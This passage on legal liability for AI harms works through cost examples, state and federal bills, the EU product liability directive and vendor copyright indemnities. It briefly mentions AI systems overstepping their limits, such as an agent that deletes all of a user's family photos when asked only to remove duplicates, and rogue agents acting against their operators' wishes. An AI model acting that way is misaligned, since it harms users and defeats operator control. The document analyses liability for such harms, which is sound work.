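The economic case for strict liability is stronger for harm to strangers than for harm to users. It assumes that victims can do little to prevent the harm, since people who expect full compensation have less reason to be careful. That assumption holds for Wolf River, which could not stop Google's tool from inventing a lawsuit, but it holds less well for someone who asks a chatbot for tax advice and can check the answer. Weil adds that dissatisfied users can move to a competitor, while strangers have no such influence over the company.

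### A $500,000 filter

Suppose an AI tool makes 100 false and damaging statements a year, each of which costs its victim $20,000. A filter that costs $500,000 a year would prevent 80 of them. The company has no specific knowledge of any statement in advance, and every victim sues. (In the United States, *Gertz* would rule out strict liability for many such statements, so the example is about incentives and does not predict how a defamation case would go.)

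| Rule | Does the company install the filter? | Company's yearly cost | Loss left with victims | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | No | $0 | $2 million | $2 million |
| Negligence | Yes | $500,000 | $400,000 | $900,000 |
| Strict liability | Yes | $900,000 | $0 | **$900,000** |

Under an intent rule, the company has no legal reason to spend anything. Under negligence, leaving out the filter is careless because the filter would prevent $1.6 million of harm for $500,000. A company without it would probably owe damages to all 100 victims, because each can show an 80% chance that the filter would have caught the statement about her, and civil courts require only that this be more likely than not. Installing the filter therefore saves the company $1.5 million.

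A strictly liable company buys the same filter, because the filter cuts its own costs from $2 million to $900,000. So when every victim sues, strict liability gives the company a reason to invest in safety. Gilrein (2026), writing for the technology trade association TechNet, told Rhode Island legislators the opposite, that strict liability "removes the incentive for investment in safety measures".

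Strict liability changes who bears the last $400,000 of harm. Desai, in *‘Strict liability’*, presents shifting this risk from the public to companies as a way to rein in AI. The shift also affects whether the tool stays on the market. If the tool earns $300,000 a year after the cost of the filter, the company keeps it under negligence but loses $100,000 a year under strict liability, so it withdraws the tool or stops it from answering questions about people. This is the right result if the tool's total value is only $300,000, because it does $400,000 of harm. If users get another $500,000 of value that they don't pay for, withdrawing the tool is a mistake.

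Vicarious liability would give the same figures as strict liability if a careful human writer would have avoided all 100 errors. The company would pay less if such a writer would also have made some of them.

### When one victim in ten sues

Many victims never learn what a chatbot told a stranger about them, and others would spend more on a lawsuit than the $20,000 they lost. If only one in ten sues, a company without the filter expects to pay $200,000 a year under either negligence or strict liability. The filter costs $500,000, so the company leaves it out, and the victims bear $1.8 million of losses.

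Courts can make up for missing claims by awarding more than the victim lost. The table shows the company's yearly cost when one victim in ten sues.

| Rule and award | Without the filter | With the filter | Does the company install it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence, actual loss | $200,000 | $500,000 | No |
| Strict liability, actual loss | $200,000 | $540,000 | No |
| Negligence, triple damages | $600,000 | $500,000 | **Yes** |
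| Strict liability, triple damages | $600,000 | $620,000 | No |
| Negligence, tenfold damages | $2 million | $500,000 | **Yes** |
| Strict liability, tenfold damages | $2 million | $900,000 | **Yes** |

Triple damages, a common multiple in American statutes, are enough to make the filter worthwhile under negligence but fall just short under strict liability. Using the filter frees a company from every negligence claim, but a strictly liable company still pays for the statements that get past it. Without any multiplier, the filter becomes worthwhile once more than 25% of victims sue under negligence, or more than 31.25% under strict liability. Gilrein is therefore partly right, because rewarding care can sometimes produce more of it.

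That advantage exists only if victims can prove carelessness, which Mark Walters could not do. If victims can prove in only half of their cases that a filter was missing, triple damages under negligence cost the company $300,000, and it goes back to operating without the filter. Under strict liability, victims don't have to prove that a filter was missing.

Mitchell Polinsky and Shavell proposed in *Punitive Damages* (1998) that courts should divide the loss by the chance that the defendant has to pay. Here that chance is one in ten, so damages would be ten times the loss. But nobody knows this chance precisely for AI errors, and it can change suddenly. If lawyers find all 100 victims and bring a class action, tenfold damages come to $20 million for $2 million of harm. Multiplying damages doesn't help under an intent rule, because a defendant who didn't intend the violation owes none.

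In this example, statutory damages would have to exceed $50,000 per claim under negligence, or $62,500 under strict liability, to make the filter worthwhile. Copyright's $750 minimum would be too low, but its $150,000 maximum for wilful infringement would be more than enough. A fixed award can also persuade more people to sue. If a third of the victims sued, ordinary damages would be enough under either rule, and making losing companies pay the victims' legal fees might persuade that many to sue without a fixed award.

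### Small users, useful tools and trivial claims

Suppose a florist puts an AI assistant on her website, and it tells a customer that a rival sells stolen roses. The rival loses $20,000 of business. The florist never saw the answer and cannot change the model. Strict liability could cost her most of a year's profit without producing a better filter, although it might lead her to remove the assistant.

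The rival also won't get much from her if she has only $5,000. Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) explains that the threat of damages has no further effect once the damages exceed what the defendant owns. A start-up with $100,000 in the bank would not buy the $500,000 filter under any rule that only threatens damages.

Lawmakers could limit strict liability to deployers, which would protect private users who only ask a question and believe the answer. In Chenevert (2026), business groups told Rhode Island's legislators that deployers are often best placed to understand the risks of a particular use, because the original developer can see little of it. That argument is reasonable for a bank with a compliance department. But the florist is also a deployer, so she would need an exemption for small businesses or a contract under which the tool-maker reimburses her.

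Chenevert also warns that Rhode Island could lose access to the most advanced models. Weil thinks such fears are overstated, because if AI is as valuable as its supporters believe, companies will still have strong reasons to develop it even if they must pay for the harm it causes. That argument is convincing when a developer earns much of what its product is worth, but less convincing when it gives the model away. Gilrein points out that a developer who gives a model away could be liable for uses it didn't know about and couldn't control, and it earns nothing from those uses to pay for the harm.

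Trivial claims become a problem when a tool gives a billion answers a day. Suppose one answer in a million contains a small falsehood that costs somebody $50. The total harm is about $18 million a year, but hardly anyone would sue over $50. If a statute set minimum damages of $1,000 per falsehood, the company could owe $365 million a year. Requiring serious harm, as English defamation law does, would remove these claims, but the victims would then bear the $18 million.

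Caps are another answer, but their effect depends on what they limit. In the filter example, with every victim suing, a cap of less than $900,000 on the company's total liability for the year would make it cheaper to go without the filter and pay up to the cap. With a cap of $10,000 on each award instead, the company would still install the filter, because it would pay $1 million without it and $700,000 with it. But each victim would recover only half of what she lost.

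The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill from a group concerned with large-scale AI risks, would make developers of the most powerful models strictly liable only if a model causes 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion of property damage or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. Deployers and users would not be liable under it, and developers could not use contracts to pass the cost on to them.

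This solves the florist's problem and rules out the trivial claims. But it would not cover any of the 100 false statements in the example, or a copied poem. Deaths count together over twelve months across all of a developer's models, so the families of 99 victims would also have to rely on existing law until the hundredth death. The bill calls frontier AI development an "abnormally dangerous activity", which answers Huberman's objection only for models capable of such disasters.

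### Can anyone insure this?

Insurance could protect the florist from ruin and make sure her rival gets paid. But Gilrein argues that Rhode Island's bill would create exposure that is difficult to "predict, mitigate, or insure against".

Some insurers are already seeking to limit their cover for AI. In November 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators to let them exclude AI-related claims. Since January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, has offered optional exclusions for claims arising from generative AI. One of them covers "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes libel and some copyright claims. Because the exclusions are optional, their release doesn't show how many businesses have lost cover. Also in January 2026, Law360's *2026 State AI Bills That Could Expand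 Liability, Insurance Risk* (2026) advised underwriters to follow the new state proposals.

Insurers introduced these exclusions while most AI claims still required proof of some fault, so strict liability did not cause them, though it could encourage more. Insurers worry particularly about correlated losses. Car crashes happen independently of one another, but a faulty update to one model could produce false accusations in 10,000 shops on the same afternoon.

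In 2025, insurers at Lloyd's of London also began to cover losses from chatbot errors, through a start-up called Armilla. The policy pays if the chatbot performs worse than expected, so it would not cover losses from one that makes mistakes at its usual rate.

A large company hardly needs insurance for errors at the usual rate. If 20 false statements get through every year and each costs $20,000, the $400,000 total is a predictable business expense. Strict liability is easier to insure than negligence in one respect, because the insurer needs to estimate how often the tool errs and how much each error costs, but not what a jury will consider careful. An insurer could make the filter a condition of cover, and legislators could make cover compulsory, as they do for cars. Compulsory cover would be a serious burden if every insurer adopted the exclusions.

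### Rhode Island and the other bills

No American state appears to have enacted general strict liability for harm caused by AI, but several are considering narrower versions.

| Measure | Who would pay | For what | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rhode Island H 8052 | Developers | Conduct that would be a civil wrong or a crime in a person, except defamation | Held for further study, March 2026 |
| New Jersey A5607 | Chatbot providers | Injury to users | In committee, November 2026 |
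| Michigan HB 6392 | Providers of AI detection tools | Injury, death or property damage after police act on a misidentification | Introduced September 2026 |

The Rhode Island General Assembly's *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2026) would make developers liable "regardless of the degree of care they exercised". The developer would be liable only if neither the user nor any company that modified the system intended the conduct or was negligent. In the phishing example, the user is innocent, so the victims could sue the developer. The Assembly explained in a statement on an earlier version that such victims probably have no claim against the user and would struggle to prove that the developer was negligent.

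The bill is closer to vicarious liability than to strict liability, because it applies only if the AI system's conduct would be wrongful in "an adult human of sound mind". Opponents nevertheless call it strict liability. The developer has a complete defence if the system met the standard of care for people who do the same job. The developer of the credit agency's tool that relied on the bankruptcy register would therefore probably owe nothing.

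The bill deals with the missing mental state by presumption. If a person who behaved as the system did would have had the required state of mind, the court presumes that the system had it too, unless the developer shows otherwise. The developer may not argue that AI systems are incapable of having mental states. Gilrein calls this an "unworkable legal fiction". For the phishing agent it seems workable enough, since a jury can decide what a person who sent those emails would have intended. The wording covers only civil wrongs, although the bill also makes developers liable for conduct that would be a crime. (The FAIRR Act's presumption for securities violations attributed the state of mind to the deployer instead.)

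Because the bill excludes defamation, it would not help Keene or Wolf River. The exception is probably there because of the constitutional fault rules. The bill's defence, however, also applies to liability "under the common law or existing statutes". Read literally, it could protect a developer that carelessly left out a cheap filter, even from an ordinary negligence claim, as long as the system performed as well as a careful person. The bill is meant to help victims, but it might take away a claim that some of them have now.

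Earlier versions of the bill were narrower, which suits the economic argument better. The Rhode Island General Assembly's *H 5224* (2025) covered only injuries to people who were not using the model, and only models above a certain size and cost. The 2026 bill dropped both limits, so a small company that fine-tunes a model counts as a developer. Chenevert's letter still describes the new bill as covering only non-users.

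Rhode Island's H8052 looks unlikely to pass. On 26 March 2026, the House Judiciary Committee recommended holding it for further study, according to BillTrack50's *RI H8052* (2026), which in Rhode Island often means the end of a bill. LegiPlex's *Rhode Island House Bill H8052* (2026) lists two earlier bills with the same purpose, one from each chamber. The Senate bill, which Weil helped design, died in June 2025 (BillTrack50, 2025).

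New Jersey's A5607 would impose strict liability in the full sense. Giella (2026), in *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard*, reports that providers would have to ensure that using their chatbots "does not cause injury to a user", and could be liable despite taking all reasonable care. The bill protects users, who can at least check an answer or change provider. It would not protect Wolf River, because the users were its customers. Another New Jersey bill, A5090, would set civil penalties of $20,000 per violation. Such penalties can deter a company even when victims don't sue, if the state finds out about the violation.

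The Michigan bill fits the theory much better. Amendment's *HB6392 Michigan* describes strict liability for the provider when its tool misidentifies a person or vehicle and the police act on the mistake. Someone the police wrongly pull from a car at gunpoint has no contract with the provider and no way to check its software.

Weil claims that strict liability avoids a patchwork of state laws because it has no compliance rules that could differ between states. These three bills suggest that a patchwork could still arise, since each makes a different kind of company pay for a different kind of harm, and a chatbot provider would have to price the liability under each one separately. MultiState's *Who Pays When AI Causes Harm?* adds that some states propose joint liability for developers and deployers, while others offer safe harbours to companies that manage their risks well.

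Federal proposals in late 2026 focus on AI agents, though they don't necessarily use strict liability. A bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers and operators of agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). Representative Lori Trahan has released a discussion draft of a Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct Act (Targeted News Service), which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to Wu (2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

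The White House prefers lawsuits to new safety rules. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reports that experts doubt whether existing law covers agents that act against their operators' wishes. Weil (2026) agrees with them in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*. Congress could also block the state proposals before any of them becomes law. In September, senators were negotiating a draft bill that would give AI companies a duty of care and override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

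## Making the tool-maker pay: the EU product liability directive and the US AI LEAD Act

Product liability law makes a manufacturer pay for harm from a defective product, regardless of what anyone at the company intended or knew. From 9 December 2026, an EU directive will extend it to AI software, and a US Senate bill, the AI LEAD Act, would do something similar under federal law. Both put the cost mainly on the tool-maker. The directive covers only injuries, damaged property and lost data, which leaves out most of the harm from unintended violations of copyright, defamation, securities and export control law. The Senate bill covers far more, but it appears to be stuck in committee.

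### Kettles, chatbots and mushrooms

William Greenman was using a power tool when a piece of wood flew out and hit him on the forehead. In *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products* (1963), California's highest court held that a manufacturer is strictly liable when a defect in its product injures someone. Other American courts soon adopted similar rules. AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025) explains that strict liability spares victims from proving specific careless acts, for which the evidence may be missing.

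The victim still has to prove a defect, and American law recognises three kinds:

- A manufacturing defect is a departure from the product's own design, such as a loose wire in one kettle out of 10,000. The maker is liable however carefully it inspected the kettles.
- A design defect affects every unit, such as a lid that falls off whenever someone pours.
- A warning defect is a missing or inadequate instruction about a danger that users would not expect.

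Most states judge designs by a risk-utility test, which weighs the danger of a design against its usefulness and the cost of a safer one. Suppose a lid lock would add $1 to the cost of each of a million kettles and prevent 40 scalds costing $50,000 each. The lock would cost $1 million and save $2 million, so a kettle without it is defective. The arithmetic is the same as in Judge Hand's formula for negligence, but the court judges the kettle, not the engineers, so the kettle is defective even if they worked diligently and never thought of a lock. In practice, the risk-utility and negligence tests often give the same answer. For warnings, most courts also ask whether the maker could reasonably have known of the danger, which is close to asking about constructive knowledge.

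It isn't clear whether a chatbot's false answer would be a manufacturing defect or a design defect. If each answer is a separate product, a false accusation of a crime is like a loose wire in one kettle, and the maker is liable for every such answer. If the product is the model, which is the same for every user, the false accusation results from its design, and the victim has to show that a safer design was practical. The second view seems more natural, because no maker knows how to build a model that is never wrong. It also makes product liability much less strict than it sounds.

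Courts may also say that a false answer is not a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people picked and ate wild mushrooms after consulting *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*, and both needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court held that product liability did not extend to the ideas in a book. The EU's highest court reached a similar result in 2021 in a case about an Austrian newspaper that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes.

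A chatbot that gave the same advice would be software, but its words would still cause the harm. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the Florida case about a teenager's suicide, the judge let product liability claims proceed to the extent that they concerned defects in the app rather than ideas expressed in it. That distinction is workable for a missing age check but much harder to apply to a false accusation, where the defect in the software and the false words are almost the same thing.

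### A claim under the new EU rules

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces a 1985 law and defines software as a product. Its recitals, the explanatory notes before the articles, say that this includes AI systems, even those that run in the cloud. They also say that information is not a product, so the directive does not solve the horseradish problem.

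Suppose a woman in Cologne buys an AI agent that comes on the market in January 2027 and asks it to remove duplicate photos from her laptop. The agent deletes all 12,000 of her family pictures, and a data recovery firm charges her €1,800 to get them back. To recover the money from the agent's maker, she has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused it.

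A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Under the directive's recitals, warnings do not make an otherwise defective product safe, so the maker can't escape liability by warning that the agent makes mistakes. A company that designs a product able to "develop unexpected behaviour" also remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

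If she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. The maker may even have to compile new documents that make the evidence understandable. The court must presume a defect in any of these situations:

- The maker fails to disclose the evidence.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage.
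- An obvious malfunction caused the damage during normal use.

If an AI tool deletes everything when told to delete duplicates, that looks like an obvious malfunction. Once the claimant has established the defect, the court presumes that it caused the loss if the damage is typical of that defect.

A further presumption covers less obvious failures. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the claimant need only show that a defect, or its causal role, is likely, and does not have to explain how the AI system works. The maker can rebut all of these presumptions.

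Knowledge matters in only one defence, and the test there is objective. A maker escapes liability if it proves that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Under the directive, this means the most advanced knowledge accessible, whatever the company itself knew. A maker that avoided testing its agent would therefore gain nothing from its ignorance. For software, the test also covers knowledge that becomes available while the maker still controls the product, for example by being able to update it.

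The directive also prevents the maker from excluding or capping its liability to her by contract. If the maker is outside the EU, she can sue its importer or any authorised representative it has in the EU. But if she had a free backup of the photos, she may have no loss to claim. If she used them partly for work, she can't claim for them.

### Which countries are ready

The new rules apply to products that come on the market after 8 December 2026. The original wording was "after 9 December", which would have left products launched on the 9th under neither the old law nor the new one, and the Council of the EU's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* corrected the date. Earlier products generally stay under the 1985 directive, but a substantial modification or update can bring them under the new rules, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). The recitals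 treat a substantial change from an AI system's continuous learning the same way.

Each country has to write the directive into its own law. In September 2026, Lanphear, Speier and Vandenberghe (2026) counted three countries that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with draft laws, seven at an early stage and five with no known progress. Januschewsky (2026) reports in *Neue Produkthaftung* that the Bundestag passed Germany's act on 8 October and that the official gazette published it on 27 October. In Austria, consultation on a draft ended on 12 November, but the government had not sent parliament a bill by 4 December.

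A woman in Vienna with the same deleted photos may therefore have a harder case than the woman in Cologne. People generally can't enforce a directive against a private company if their country has failed to adopt it. She would have to rely on Austria's existing act or seek compensation from the state. The courts must interpret that act in line with the directive as far as the act's wording allows.

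EU countries aren't supposed to make the rules stricter or more lenient except where the directive permits it, but differences are already emerging. Finland will use the directive's option to keep excluding the defence based on undiscoverable defects. Finland and Sweden have also dropped the word "excessive" from the test of difficulty, so claimants there could get the presumption more easily. Lanphear and colleagues, who write for defence lawyers, doubt that the directive allows this change and expect claimants to look for the most favourable country to sue in.

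### The losses it leaves out

The directive compensates only human beings, and only for death or personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property they don't use exclusively for work, and loss of data they don't use for work. Recital 24 says that purely financial loss, invasions of privacy and discrimination do not trigger liability by themselves.

| Field | Typical loss | Under the directive |
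|---|---|---|
| Copyright | The poet's licence fee, or the damages a user has to pay him | Not covered: purely financial, and copying a poem does not damage it |
| Defamation | Reputation, cancelled contracts | Not covered, unless the victim suffers a medically recognised injury |
| Securities | Investors' losses | Not covered: purely financial |
| Export control | The exporter's fine | Not covered: purely financial, and the exporter is usually a company |

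The same gap exists for AI agents that handle money. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) notes that the directive makes a company that sells an agent under its own brand liable for harm to people but not for lost money. It also reports that JPMorgan makes the client bear an AI agent's losses.

A victim of defamation can realistically claim under the directive only for psychological injury. Suppose an AI search summary says that a teacher in Lyon is serving a life sentence for murder, and she develops severe depression and can't work for six months. The directive covers depression if a doctor certifies it, along with all the financial losses that result, including her lost salary. But she would still have to persuade a court that the summary was a defect in software rather than mere information, and that a false statement about her is a failure of safety. A solar company in Wolf River's position,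 which lost contracts over an invented lawsuit, could not claim at all, because the directive compensates only human beings.

The directive preserves people's other claims under national law, so the Munich publishers could still get their order against Google.

### What the withdrawn AI Liability Directive would have added

In September 2022, the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for harm that product liability does not cover. It would have applied to any loss that national law protects against, including financial loss and damage to reputation, and both companies and individuals could have used it. It did not create strict liability, so claimants would still have had to show fault under national law, but it would have made two parts of the proof easier.

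Under the proposal, a court could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about a high-risk AI system suspected of causing harm. If a defendant refused, the court would have presumed that it had breached its duty of care. The court could also have presumed that a company's carelessness caused what its AI system did, if this was reasonably likely and, for a system that was not high-risk, if proving it would have been excessively difficult. Suppose the Munich publishers had sought damages for lost customers. They would have had to prove that Google was careless, for example in failing to compare its overviews with their sources, and that the false overview drove customers away. The court could have presumed that the carelessness led to the false overview.

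The publishers would still have had to prove Google's carelessness and their own losses. The proposal also wouldn't have helped much where a national rule requires intent, because a presumption of causation doesn't establish intent. It would have helped most in cases like Wolf River's, where a claimant has lost money and can point to a missing precaution but can't show what happened inside the model.

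The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of its effort to simplify EU law. In October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament asked for the proposal to be revived or for a new liability act, according to *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Swedish centre-right member Arba Kokalari replied that the AI Act already gives the EU a full rulebook. This is a weak answer for victims, because the AI Act mainly sets out companies' duties and the fines for breaching them, and does not give victims a claim for compensation.

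The Dutch Green MEP Kim van Sparrentak compared AI to a phone charger that explodes in someone's house, for which everyone expects the manufacturer to pay. The new product directive covers the kind of harm an exploding charger causes, such as injuries and burned furniture. If Parliament wants AI companies to pay for ruined reputations without proof of fault, reviving the 2022 text would not be enough.

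### The AI LEAD Act

US Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced their bill in September 2025. The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025) would create a federal product liability claim against the developers of AI systems. A claimant could win by proving any one of these:

- The developer did not take reasonable care in the design.
- It did not take reasonable care with instructions or warnings.
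- The system did not live up to an express promise about it.
- The system was in a "defective condition unreasonably dangerous" when used or misused in a foreseeable way.

Under the AI LEAD Act, a claimant who alleges careless design normally has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. The bill counts "unexpected skills or behaviors" as part of the design, so a developer can't treat an accusation invented by its AI as separate from the design. A claimant who alleges inadequate warnings must prove that the developer knew of the risk or reasonably should have foreseen it.

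The last claim is strict, so the developer is liable even if it "exercised all possible care". The bill requires proof of an alternative design only for the claim based on carelessness, and it doesn't say what makes a system unreasonably dangerous under the strict claim. A victim who can't prove an alternative design could therefore use the strict claim instead, unless courts read the same requirement into it.

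The AI LEAD Act defines harm to include "financial or reputational injury", which the EU directive leaves out. Investors who lost money because an AI tool wrote a false growth figure could try to sue the tool's developer without proving scienter. A poet could argue that a chatbot without a filter against copying has a defective design. Such a claim would bypass the Supreme Court's ruling in *Cox v. Sony*, but the bill does not mention copyright, so courts might doubt that Congress intended that result.

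Defamation is harder, because Congress can't remove the fault requirements that the Supreme Court has drawn from the First Amendment. The bill's findings say that it sets product liability rules "without implicating expressive speech", which is hard to reconcile with liability for reputational harm caused by words alone. Jimmy Keene, whom Google's tool called a murderer, could still have to prove actual malice if he sued under the bill.

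Companies may also be unable to sue under the bill. Its headings refer to harm to a "business or consumer", and its definition of a claimant includes corporations, but the section on who may sue lists only government lawyers, individuals and classes of individuals. This may be a drafting mistake. Read literally, though, it gives Wolf River, the defamation victim with the largest documented losses, no claim under the bill for its lost contracts, and an exporter could not recover a fine.

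The bill limits the liability of deployers, a term it defines broadly enough to include anyone who uses an AI system. They are liable as developers only if they substantially modify the system or intentionally misuse it. Otherwise, a court must dismiss a deployer if the developer is before the court and able to pay. If the developer is insolvent or out of reach, the deployer can be liable in its place, with a right to claim the money back from the developer. The florist whose website assistant accuses a rival of selling stolen roses would probably be dismissed from the case if she used a large American developer's model, but she could owe the whole amount if the developer was a bankrupt start-up.

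The bill would also ban contract terms that waive rights or unreasonably limit liability, and would apply to harm that happened before it became law. Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* warns that applying the law retroactively could raise due process concerns. The Senate referred the bill to its Judiciary Committee in 2025, and PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act* page still listed it as introduced at the end of August 2026.

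### A safe harbour, and the fight over state laws

Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Republican, proposed nearly the opposite in June 2025. Her Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act, or RISE Act, would protect AI developers from civil claims over errors when a professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses the tool to serve a client. In return, developers would have to publish technical documentation about the model and its instructions, explain its known limitations to professionals, and update these documents within 30 days of releasing a new version or discovering a new kind of failure. The protection would not cover recklessness or wilful misconduct.

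Suppose a lawyer's AI tool invents a precedent, the lawyer files it unchecked, and the client loses $50,000. Under the AI LEAD Act, the client could try to sue the developer as well as the lawyer, while under the RISE Act only the lawyer would normally pay. The RISE Act's approach has some merit, because lawyers already have a duty to check, and developers could publish their error rates without creating evidence against themselves. But because the protection depends on disclosure, a developer could sell a very unreliable tool and keep its immunity by disclosing how unreliable it is. The RISE Act would not protect Google against Wolf River, whose customers were not consulting a professional. The bill does not appear to have become law.

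Federal pre-emption, the power of federal law to override state law, would affect all the state proposals. In 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on many state AI rules, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself. As of early December 2026, no general federal statute overriding state AI laws appears to be in force, although senators have been negotiating one.

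The effect of any such statute on victims would depend on which state laws it overrode. If it overrode only laws written specifically for AI, Rhode Island could not pass its bill on developer liability, but Wolf River could still sue under ordinary defamation law. If it also overrode ordinary civil claims, victims could lose those claims and get nothing in return. The AI LEAD Act, by contrast, overrides state laws only where they conflict with it and lets states adopt stronger protections.

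AI Frontiers argues for a single federal rule because small developers can't afford lawyers for every state. Thirty-eight states together enacted about 100 AI measures in 2025, according to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*. The AI LEAD Act would not solve that problem, since developers would have to follow both it and any stricter state rules.

### Is the maker the right one to pay?

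A maker can correct an error for everyone at once. Suppose 500,000 businesses use the same chatbot, and each would have to spend $200 a year to catch a recurring error. Together they would spend $100 million a year, when the maker might fix the error for $2 million. The maker also has the test results and can change the model, while the florist can only remove the chatbot.

The maker of a tool can also spread the cost of harm across its customers. Justice Roger Traynor of California made this argument in 1944, in a case about an exploding Coca-Cola bottle. An injury can ruin one person, but a manufacturer can insure against it and add a little to the price of every bottle. If a tool with 20 million subscribers causes $40 million of harm a year, the maker can cover it by charging each subscriber $2 more a year.

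On the other hand, the user decides what the tool is for. The same model can write a birthday poem or part of a share offering. A company that asks it for a growth figure knows that an error could cost investors millions, and can check the answer against its own accounts. The maker may earn only a few cents from the request. If it had to pay for every such loss, it would have to raise prices for everyone or refuse financial work.

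The EU directive sensibly makes the effect of a user's fault depend on who is injured. The fault does not reduce what the maker owes to a stranger, but victims who were themselves careless can lose some or all of their compensation. So if a user ignores a safety update and the tool injures both the user and a neighbour, the neighbour can recover in full but the user may not.

Makers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have much less control over them after release. If Google's search tool produces a false statement that someone committed a crime, Google can change the tool the same day. A company that has published a model's weights can release a better version, but it can't make anyone switch or stop people from removing the safeguards.

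The directive exempts free and open-source software unless someone develops or supplies it commercially. A business that builds such software into its product is liable for the software's defects. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the maker's control and puts it on the market also counts as a manufacturer. The directive leaves open when a large company that gives its model away is acting commercially. Januschewsky, who is preparing his first app for other users, suspects that a business connection matters more than whether the model is free.

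The AI LEAD Act works less well here. A developer escapes the strict claim if a substantial modification was the only cause of the harm, but a change counts as substantial only if the developer had not "authorized or reasonably anticipated" it. Open licences usually authorise almost any modification. The original developer could therefore stay liable for what a stranger did to its model, while the stranger argues that the change was authorised and so not substantial. A better rule would base liability on who could still have prevented the harm when it happened.

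### Promises to pay users' copyright claims

Contracts already shift some liability to tool-makers. Starting in 2023, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI promised to defend certain customers against copyright claims over AI output and to pay the resulting damages. The companies often revise their terms, and the conditions below come from versions published between 2023 and 2025.

| Company | Who benefits | When the promise fails |
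|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Commercial customers of covered AI products | The customer turned off the required filters or tried to produce infringing material |
| Google | Customers of listed business services | The customer knew or should have known that the output was likely to infringe, bypassed filters or source citations, or kept using the output after a complaint |
| OpenAI | Business and API customers | The customer knew or should have known that the output was infringing or likely to infringe, ignored safety features, or modified the output |

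The freelancer who unknowingly published eight lines of another writer's poem would probably get nothing if she had used a free personal account. If she had used a business account, Google or OpenAI could still argue that she should have known, because she could have searched for a distinctive line. If she had also changed a few words to suit the garden centre, OpenAI could argue that she had modified the output, even though the infringing lines came from its model.

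These promises generally don't cover defamation, investors' losses or export fines. OpenAI and Google also excluded trademark claims over output that customers use in trade, so the bakery owner who printed Minions on her cake boxes might get help with Universal's copyright claim but have to defend against a trademark claim herself.
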